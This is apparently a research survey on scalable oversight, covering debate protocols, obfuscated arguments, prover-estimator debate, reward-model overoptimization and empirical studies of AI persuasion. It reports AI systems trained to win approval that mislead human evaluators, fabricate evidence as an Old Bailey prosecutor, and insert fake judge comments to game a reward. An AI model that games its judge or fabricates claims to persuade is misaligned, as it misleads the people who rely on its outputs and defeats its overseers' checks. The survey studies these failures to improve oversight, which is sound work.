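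The comparison with arithmetic depends on having a proof that covers every input, and checking pairs proves only a limit on how far the score can underrate a text. In the example of 1,000 statements that look independent in pairs, the text can be at most 9% likely, so treating the statements as independent underrates an accurate text by at most 7.6 nats, which a fixed allowance could cover. But the statements may also be impossible together, and the text would still score −10.05. No fixed allowance protects the overseers from a text whose contradictions don't show up in pairs.

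Hubinger suggested a way to catch contradictions between conversations, which he called "cross-examination of the zeroth debater". In ordinary cross-examination, a critic can question copies of a debater from earlier in the same debate. Hubinger would also let the critic question a copy that has not yet seen the debate's topic, and cite its answers about something else. In Irving's example, the critic of the stimulus recommendation could ask such a copy about the minimum wage.

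Hubinger connected the idea to his own proposal for AI safety via market making, in which one model predicts what a human will come to believe and another tries to change that prediction by showing the human new information. The second model may point to the first one's predictions on other questions, which puts pressure on the predictions to be consistent. He considered the predicting model a kind of z.

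He conceded that neither method helps if the contradiction is spread over so many statements that no one can show it to a human. Both methods assume that any relevant argument has a short summary, and he thought this was very similar to the n-way assumption. He also considered letting the transcript contain links to further text, so that a human who reads only a small part can ask the model about the rest. In theory this extends the method to every problem a computer can solve at all, but he called the practical implications very unclear.

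### Obfuscated arguments

People had already produced contradictions spread out in this way in debates. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls them obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument has many steps, only a few are faulty, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument, so the judge hears much the same thing in both cases.

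Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two unknown primes. An honest debater can show that it is not prime with a quick test that doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could use that ability to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano chose this trick because it is easy to follow, and didn't think it would defeat debate, since a judge can learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes.

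They also gave a method that works for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A with a 50% chance of being true and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way with a new statement, which makes four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and only one is false.

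This is the joint-probability problem again. Each of the 1,024 assertions is about 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who treated them as independent would give the whole set a probability of 37%, or a score of −1.0, when the real probability is zero.

Barnes and Christiano's rules let debaters account for dependence by stating how likely each answer is given the earlier ones. With the two assertions about A, the honest debater says 50% for the first and 0% for the second if the first is true. With 1,024 assertions, the honest probabilities start at 1,023/1,024, fall to 1/2 at the next-to-last assertion and reach 0 at the last. Their product is 0, which is the correct probability that all the assertions are true. But the judge would have to decide whether the last assertion must be false if the other 1,023 are true, and that depends on the whole argument. A dishonest critic of a sound argument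 could state the same probabilities.

In debates about physics, Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every problem they studied, and that these looked no different from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them already had about 30 steps each when less than half written out. The largest disagreement over any final step was about 100% against 96%, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

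They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it contains many flaws. Checking one random assertion in the recipe has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one. In practice, debaters could establish only what they could have written out in full for someone to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted that limit in their doubly-efficient debate. The limit is severe for background text because the overseers want debate mainly for texts too large to check in full.

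### Prover-estimator debate

In May 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things that debate needs. The following month, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offered rules under which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover (Alice), defends an answer. The other, the estimator (Bob), only states probabilities.

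1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states how likely he thinks "yes" is. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that Bob's figure agrees with her answer.
2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob states probabilities for them.
3. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim, which may differ from the one he gave before. Alice says whether his earlier figure was too high or too low. She gains in proportion to the difference if she is right about the direction, and loses as much if she is wrong.
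4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat the process with it. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each time.
5. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to choose one subclaim to attack, and he would pick the false one a tenth of the time. Now he can give each subclaim a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, and a human judges that subclaim immediately, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. On average, she no longer gains anything from an argument with a flaw that nobody can locate.

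Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her average reward below

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

Here d is the number of rounds, and η is an error that Bob can reduce by computing more. The number ρ measures how fragile Alice's arguments are. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, his probability for the main claim must be off by at most ρε. If Alice always tells the truth, can answer every subclaim herself and finds arguments this stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, so she does best by being honest. If she only has unstable arguments, she may lose even when she is right. The limit on a dishonest Alice's reward doesn't depend on stability.

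### What stability costs

A claim that needs any two of three subclaims to be true has a ρ of 1.5, while a claim that needs all q of its subclaims has a ρ of q, because small errors about each one can add up. Training needs on the order of ρ^d debates, where d is the number of rounds, before Bob's objections produce a useful signal. Six rounds of two-out-of-three claims lead to 729 basic claims but need on the order of only 1.5⁶, or about 11, debates. Ten rounds of halving a text whose sentences must all be true lead to 1,024 sentences and need on the order of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, debates. For an argument of this form, the protocol does no better than picking sentences at random.

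The plausibility score is the log probability that everything in z is true, so it has this form. If the overseers asked only whether most of each passage is true, they would get stable arguments, but 40 pages of sound economics with one false sentence about interest rates would easily pass.

Dependence between statements also caused an error in the first version of the theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrects. Suppose a conclusion fails if at least two of three pieces of evidence are wrong, and Bob gives each piece a 10% chance of being wrong. The conclusion fails 2.8% of the time if the mistakes are independent, but can fail 15% of the time if they always come in pairs. The original definition of stability limited Bob's errors about each subclaim given the ones before it. The corrected definition limits only the error in each subclaim's overall probability, so a stable argument has to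 survive mistakes that coincide.

The protocol reduces the joint-probability problem to a few statements at a time, but Bob must still give a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims in a round. The size of his computation therefore includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over questions drawn from a fixed distribution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't claim that the judge can tell who is right in every debate. If debates overrated one text in 10,000, the average would hardly change, but a large search would tend to find and keep such a text.

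Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain summary of the June 2025 version, that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. They leave open whether a human who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if the pieces are independent. This is a small version of the question Irving's notes raised about z.

Barnes admired the technical work but wrote in the comments that it should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post. The difficulty in those examples was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol can always avoid accepting false arguments by also rejecting honest ones that look similar. She thought the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including ordinary proofs.

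Barnes saw two remaining hopes. One is that obfuscated arguments turn out to be rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. The other is that somebody designs a protocol that recognizes when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw if one existed. A mathematician who tests a number for primality would know where to look for a flaw in the proof behind the test, but not where to look for the number's factors. Irving agreed and said that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

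He also acknowledged that Bob has to know what Alice knows. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to steer the argument in ways Bob can't answer. Scoring z this way would require keeping the critic as capable as the program that proposes the text.

The one published attempt to train models on the protocol did not train them well enough to test it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on questions about long reading passages, with larger models standing in for the human judge. They trained the estimator directly to give accurate probabilities, but its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's rewards were mostly negative or near zero, and its behaviour hardly changed during training. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

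Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and how language models learn. They say scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but they have little evidence for this, since their main experiments used a model with one billion parameters and their largest model had eight billion. They don't think the result refutes the theory. They kept the debates shallow to save computing time and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they never tested whether an estimator works against an obfuscated argument.

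## Evidence on text optimized against human judgment

Experiments can measure whether text becomes convincing faster than it becomes true when a program optimizes it for human approval. The answer partly determines how far people can rely on the plausibility score.

Some lag of truth behind approval is unavoidable. In the earlier example where warrant and error varied equally, half of every gain in score came from error, yet a stronger search still found better-warranted text. It would be worrying if truth stalled or declined while approval kept rising. Researchers have looked for this in chatbot responses, reading-comprehension answers, computer programs, political arguments and courtroom speeches. None of these researchers asked for the prior probability of a text or rewarded text for helping people predict recorded answers, so their results bear on imitative generalization only by analogy.

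### Overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard curves for how the true quality of responses changes as they are optimized against a learned judge. Paying people to rate responses at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses, then optimized responses against a small model and scored the results with the gold model.

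They tried best-of-n selection and also reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, step by step, so that it produces higher-scoring responses. They measured search strength by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The best of 1,000 responses is therefore 5.9 nats from a typical one. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold scores followed

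$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The number α sets how fast true quality improves at first, and β sets how soon the improvement reverses. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If quality peaked at the best of 100 responses (3.6 nats), for example, the whole gain would be gone at 14.5 nats, the best of about 5 million. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak.

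Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 responses, and it accurately predicted the results for searches of 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

The decline matters because regressional Goodhart, the mild kind, cannot produce one. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, as responses become unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

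Barnes's procedure has people rate new candidates as the search proceeds, and the curves can be used to estimate how much this might help. If reinforcement learning covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained judge for each, the final gold score is βd ln k higher than with a single stage. Gao and colleagues derived this formula by assuming that α and β stay constant between stages and that distances add up, and they expected the formula to fail beyond some number of stages.

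The curves are limited evidence about background text because they show how far a learned judge departs from the gold model that serves as its rater, but not how far the gold model departs from the truth. If the gold model shared a misconception with every human reader, text that exploited the misconception would count as an improvement.

Later work has extended the curves but has not removed this limit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for a known bias towards long answers did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

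Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much search a given number of ratings can support. In their model the true quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A search of K nats that relies on M comparisons can improve quality by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1, then 10,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 4.5 standard deviations, and 100 million support 6.2. Ten thousand times as many ratings therefore raise the ceiling by only 39%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

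Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with ln(pM). For 10,000 relevant comparisons, that is about 9 nats, equivalent to choosing the best of about 27,000 texts. Unlike the example of rare manipulative texts, this gives overseers a rough idea of when to stop optimizing. But the raters in the model prefer the better response except for random noise, so the advice covers errors from having too few ratings, not errors that most raters share.

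### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Learning about shared errors requires showing people optimized text. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common practice of training a language model to score well with a reward model.

In one of Wen and colleagues' tasks, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. They trained it once against a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and once against a reward model built from chatbot users' general preferences. The other task was programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

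Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Wen and colleagues determined which answers were correct using a key from several readers with no time limit, and which programs were correct using an average of 34 tests per problem.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
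| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models were wrong about as often as before, but people believed them more. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

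The untrained model had also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsense, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented statistics looked authoritative. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

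This is direct evidence that optimizing against a learned judge can produce text that fools people as well as the judge. It fits the earlier expectation that a learned judge would pick up the effects of ordinary persuasive devices. However, the evaluators had only three minutes to judge passages that take about a quarter of an hour to read, and people judging background text would presumably get more time. The models were also small (7 billion parameters) and are several generations old.

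Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This somewhat supports relying on a data-fit term. But the test questions were the same kind as the training questions, so the experiment didn't test claims that matter only for target questions.

### Political persuasion and accuracy

In Wen's experiments, falsehoods became more believable but not more common. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that they can also become more common. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with language models that tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues, and reported their agreement before and after. Political positions can't be scored as correct or incorrect, so the researchers checked the roughly 467,000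 factual claims that the models made in support. A language model with web search rated each claim, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

One condition closely resembles a search for high plausibility. A reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is about 1.6 nats of selection per turn, or 11 over a typical seven-turn conversation. With openly available Llama models, persuasion rose by 2.32 percentage points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. The gain in persuasion was smaller for models from the leading companies, perhaps because their replies varied less.

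By contrast, training models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points and did not detectably change persuasion. This is mildly encouraging for drawing background text from a model of good examples instead of searching for the highest-scoring text, although the training largely failed in its aim of making the models more persuasive.

The larger losses of accuracy came from prompts and from companies' own training. Asking the models to use many facts and pieces of evidence made them 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade did. Under that prompt, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier GPT-4o, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

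In the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the models averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, with 16.0% inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations contained about three times as many true claims as the average and about seven times as many false ones.

The reliability of background text depends on how likely all its claims are to be true together. If the claims were independent and each had the average chance of being true, the log probability of the whole set would be about −1.0 nats for an average conversation and −7.8 nats for the most persuasive ones. Persuasion was measured by agreement with a policy, though, not by ratings of plausibility. People asked directly whether everything in a text is true might penalize the extra claims, but the experiments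 on the conjunction fallacy suggest that they might not penalize them enough.

It is less clear whether the false claims contributed to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that they were a by-product of making more claims. Persuasion did not rise with the number of inaccurate claims after they controlled for the total number of claims. They also told one model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

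*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The study prompted existing models and did not train any to persuade, so it is evidence about readers more than about optimization. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When limited to messages of human length at human typing speed, the models made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

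Readers seemed almost unable to tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of just 0.05 with readers' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. If ratings of background text were similarly insensitive, text selected for high ratings would contain about the same share of false claims as the drafts the search program proposed. That would be less bad than a search that favored falsehoods, but people would have no reason to trust the selected text more than a random draft.

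These readers chatted for about 14 minutes and had little reason to look anything up. Time may also help, since the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Overseers could ask for a second rating after a delay, but this would improve the plausibility score only if people lose confidence in false claims faster than in true ones, and the overall decline does not show that they do.

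### Training against an AI juror

Choosing the best of a dozen replies is a limited form of search. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) went further in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using reinforcement learning to train models for persuasion alone. Their main setting used 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model played the prosecutor and was supposed to argue only from a fixed list of evidence. A larger one played the juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

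The prosecutor with 4 billion parameters moved a juror who began at 10% to an average of 59% before training and 96% after 100 training steps. Those averages correspond to odds of about 1.4 to 1 and 24 to 1, a difference of 2.8 nats in log odds. The evidence in the cases stayed the same, though clearer argument may account for some of the gain. During training, the prosecutor went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six. Fabrication also increased in two settings outside the training, selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

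Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 of these exchanges to see which tactics were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, adjusting for case difficulty and experimental set-up. Fabrication, misrepresenting the evidence and pressing the juror to change its mind had some of the strongest associations. Some honest tactics, such as appeals to logic, were also associated with larger shifts.

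This result looks worse than those of the political experiments, where false claims had no special advantage. One likely reason is that the Old Bailey prosecutors had a short list of evidence and could add to it only by making things up, whereas a model arguing about politics has plenty of true facts to draw on. Background text about poorly understood subjects may be closer to the courtroom case, since few facts are established and a confident guess is easy to write. Another possible reason is that an AI juror and human readers have different weaknesses.

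The question the judge is asked also seems to matter. The same language model served as juror and, separately, as an auditor that checked speeches for claims missing from the evidence list. As auditor, it found fabrications in nearly all the speeches of a prosecutor trained against the sceptical juror. A judge may therefore accept a text as a whole but reject parts of it when asked about them specifically, if there is a record to check them against.

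Wei and colleagues then tried to prevent the fabrication. Training the prosecutor to recognize invented evidence made it almost perfectly accurate at that task, but it used improper tactics about as often as before. Subtracting points for each kind of improper tactic that the auditor found reduced their number by more than half. It also made the gain in persuasion smaller, about 27% instead of roughly 75% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The penalty was better at removing pressure and threats than at removing distortions, which are the bigger danger in background text.

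The penalty is the closest thing to a data-fit term in these studies, because it compares text with a record. Its results suggest that adding a second term to the objective can change what the search finds, but that a moderately weighted one leaves many falsehoods in place even where the record contradicts them.

### Optimizing readable instructions

The experiments with trained persuaders changed a model's weights. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and colleagues instead optimized the text itself, as imitative generalization would. The highest-scoring instructions described the exploits they used in plain English.

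A summary by MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, describes two additions. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to guide the rewriting, which strengthened the search while keeping its results in words. They also looked for ways to shorten the finished instructions, which were harder to interpret when they contained useless and distracting passages. Background text could accumulate such passages too, unless the plausibility score removes them, as Christiano expected it to.

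The project is best seen as a comparison case for imitative generalization, because its instructions did not have to look believable to a reader. Nobody has published the matching experiment, in which the same search also optimizes for human approval of the text.

### A direct test

An experiment that combined these groups' existing methods could measure how search strength affects the truth of the chosen text, with and without a data-fit term.

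The experimenters would need subjects on which they know the truth and their readers do not, such as crop yields in obscure districts or fish catches at small ports. They might choose 100. For each subject, records from earlier years would supply 50 known questions, and the experimenters would hold back the later years as target questions. A model of human writing would draft 10,000 background texts per subject. Each text would make ten claims, five that affect predictions for the earlier years and five that affect only predictions for the later ones. Fixing the number of claims would prevent a text from winning just by making more of them.

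A learned judge would score every draft for plausibility, and a model of human predictions would score its fit to the known questions. Scoring fit takes 50 million predictions, which is practical with a small model. The experimenters would then select the best of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 drafts, corresponding to 0, 1.4, 3.6, 5.9 and 8.2 nats of search. They would do this three times, using the plausibility score alone, the fit score alone, and the sum of the two.

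People would need to evaluate only the 1,300 winning texts, counting the random drafts once. One group of readers, who had not seen the recorded answers, would rate how likely each text was to be true. Another group would use the text to answer the target questions and some known questions that the search had not used. Fact-checkers with the full records would mark each claim as true or false. With 20 readers per text, the experiment would need 26,000 readings, about a third of the number of people in the political persuasion study.

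The most informative figure would be the share of true claims among those that matter only for the later years. Each combination of objective and search strength would provide 500 such claims. If the claims were independent, about 350 would be enough to detect a fall from 70% true to 60% by the usual statistical standards. The other 150 or so allow for some tendency of claims in the same text to be right or wrong together.

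- If selecting for plausibility alone raises both the ratings and the share of true claims, human judgment contains information that survives the search.
- If the ratings rise and the share of true claims does not, the search is finding persuasive text, as it did with Wen's evaluators.
- If the share rises up to the best of 100 and has fallen by the best of 10,000, plausibility follows a curve like Gao's, and overseers would have an estimate of where to stop.

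Adding the data-fit term should improve the claims that the known questions test. The experiment would show whether it also improves the untested claims, perhaps because texts that are right about the past tend to be right about the future. If text chosen by the combined score did worse on the later years than text chosen by data fit alone, the plausibility score would be making the text less accurate on the claims that nothing else can check.

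Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. First, some trials could use texts about an invented country whose rules the experimenters drew at random, using odds they told the readers. The experimenters would then know the exact warranted prior of every text and could measure the judging error in nats. Second, they could retrain the learned judge on readers' ratings of the winning texts and repeat the search. Any gap that closed after retraining would have come from the judge's poor imitation of people, and any gap that remained would probably be the readers' own error.

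A good result at 8 nats would not show that stronger searches are safe, because a pool of 10,000 drafts might contain no manipulative text. A further trial should therefore replace random drafting with a program trained by reinforcement learning to raise the score, as Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutors. It should also check whether the program's texts are true at regular points during training.

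## Evidence on whether debate and AI assistance improve judges' accuracy

In the persuasion experiments, no opponent argued against the persuader. Supporters of debate expect an opponent to keep the judge accurate as the persuader gets stronger, because the opponent gets stronger too. Sceptics point out that the judge stays the same, so both sides may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Researchers test this with questions whose answers they know. A judge, either a person or an AI model weaker than the debaters, reads a debate and picks an answer, and the researchers count how often the judge is right. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed. Many experiments also include an information gap, meaning the debaters can read a text that the judge can't.

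### Reading-comprehension experiments, 2022 to 2024

The early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Each argument came with up to three short quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story, too little time to read it all. They were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments, and least accurate when they saw neither.

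The group's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counterarguments. Judges answered each question twice, once after each round, with up to five minutes each time. Judges who read arguments and counterarguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, and abstained on the rest. Judges who saw only the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study found no sign that the arguments helped.

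In later experiments, the judge couldn't read the story. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than a single adviser in this setting when skilled people debated. Debate didn't help when GPT-4 debated, according to the survey of earlier work in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that optimizing AI debaters improved results. It compares 23 configurations of several language models, some of which generated many arguments and kept the one an AI judge found most convincing. The more persuasive the debaters were, the more often the judge reached the right answer. People who judged the debates were also more accurate than people who heard a single adviser.

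With a single adviser, the trend went the other way. Julian Michael described a flaw in this comparison in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The AI judge believed the adviser about 90% of the time. If the adviser defends the right answer in half the cases, such a judge can't be right more than 60% of the time, however good the arguments are.

Debate's advantage shrank when the judge had all the information. In 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind tested weaker AI judges on maths, coding, logic and image problems as well as reading. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe the gains over a single adviser in those tests as smaller, and suggest that some of debate's earlier success came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

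### Why optimization can harm advice without harming debate

A more persuasive adviser gets the judge to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, so the effects may cancel out.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how. Let s be an AI system's persuasive skill, and let t be the extra help it gets from arguing for the truth. The log odds that the judge accepts an adviser's answer are s + t if the answer is right and s − t if it is wrong. In a debate, the judge weighs one case against the other, so the log odds of choosing the right answer are

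$$(s + t) - (s - t) = 2t$$

The table assumes that t is 0.5 and that the adviser defends the right answer half the time.

| Skill (s) | Judge accepts a right answer | Judge accepts a wrong answer | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 60% | 73% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 55% | 73% |
| 3 | 97% | 92% | 52% | 73% |

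Skill has no effect on the debate, which also starts higher because the judge hears two cases. The judge in this model doesn't adjust for the adviser's skill, but a judge who knew s could subtract it and stay at 62%.

Debate is safe in the model only while t stays high enough and the debaters are evenly matched. If the dishonest debater has a trick worth b nats that its opponent can't use, the log odds that the right answer wins fall to 2t − b. If the trick is worth more than 1 nat, the wrong answer usually wins.

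The evidence about t is mixed. Khan's more persuasive debaters gained more when they argued for right answers than for wrong ones, so t grew with skill. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a study of single advisers, found that truth helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones. It raises the possibility that this advantage will shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. When people started out unsure of the answer, true and false positions were equally persuasive, which would make t zero. Overseers who need help with background text will usually be unsure too.

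*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that language models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. This tendency would help judges reach the truth only when the model's opinion is correct.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a follow-up to Khan's work, addressed the judge's gullibility by using a judge with calibrated probabilities, and trained Llama models to debate. Michael said that debate was the only arrangement in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy. On hard questions, judges were right 65.7% of the time with debate and 56.7% with a single adviser.

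Hearing both sides seems to explain much of that gain. When judges read arguments from two opposing advisers who didn't respond to each other, they were right on 62.0% of the hard questions. On easy questions, they did almost as well with two separate advisers (82.2%) as with a debate (82.5%), and one round of debate was as useful as two. So there is better evidence that judges benefit from an opposing case than that they benefit from rebuttals.

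### Debate as a training signal

Most early experiments either gave the debaters no further training or trained them to defend assigned answers. By 2026, several groups were using debate to train a model to give better answers, which is closer to using debate to choose background text.

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model, the solver, on competition-style maths problems. They rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model, the judge, accepted its solution, and used the correct answers only to measure progress. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete.

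They then had the same model also play a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when they trained the solver on the correct answers. The two-point gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That matters more because people without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

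The critic also needed a word limit. In trials without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of up to 150 words, but they note that short critiques can't always explain a subtle error. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

In another experiment, they rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant attacking the solution or supporting it. The critic learned only slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A model that can tell a background text is false may therefore still fail to convince a judge.

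The solver also learned to exploit Kenton's judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. Barnes's procedure uses comparisons to train the learned judge. People may not share this weakness, but the result casts some doubt on whether comparisons are the safer way to collect ratings.

*RL on debate games* describes a similar experiment on easier maths problems, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both debaters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. It reports one training run per condition. Debate raised the solver's accuracy more than a single-adviser reward did. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

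The solver improved anyway, presumably because good solutions still fared better than bad ones. Plausibility scores have to be more accurate, because the objective adds them to data fit, so the differences between texts must be the right number of nats. A critic who took 5 nats off every text would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same. But a critic who took 5 nats off for every surprising claim, true or false, would favour texts that contain nothing unexpected.

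### Varying the search strength

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* contains the closest match to a search for background text. It varied how strongly the solver and the critic searched. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker judge scored the results. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the solver chose the best of 1, 10 or 20 solutions while the critic chose the best of up to 10 critiques.

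On programming problems, a stronger search raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Approval was lower, and accuracy rose. A critic also helped with formal proofs, but a rebuttal then lowered accuracy. Giving the solver more room to think helped more than debate did. On puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, the search improved accuracy even without a critic.

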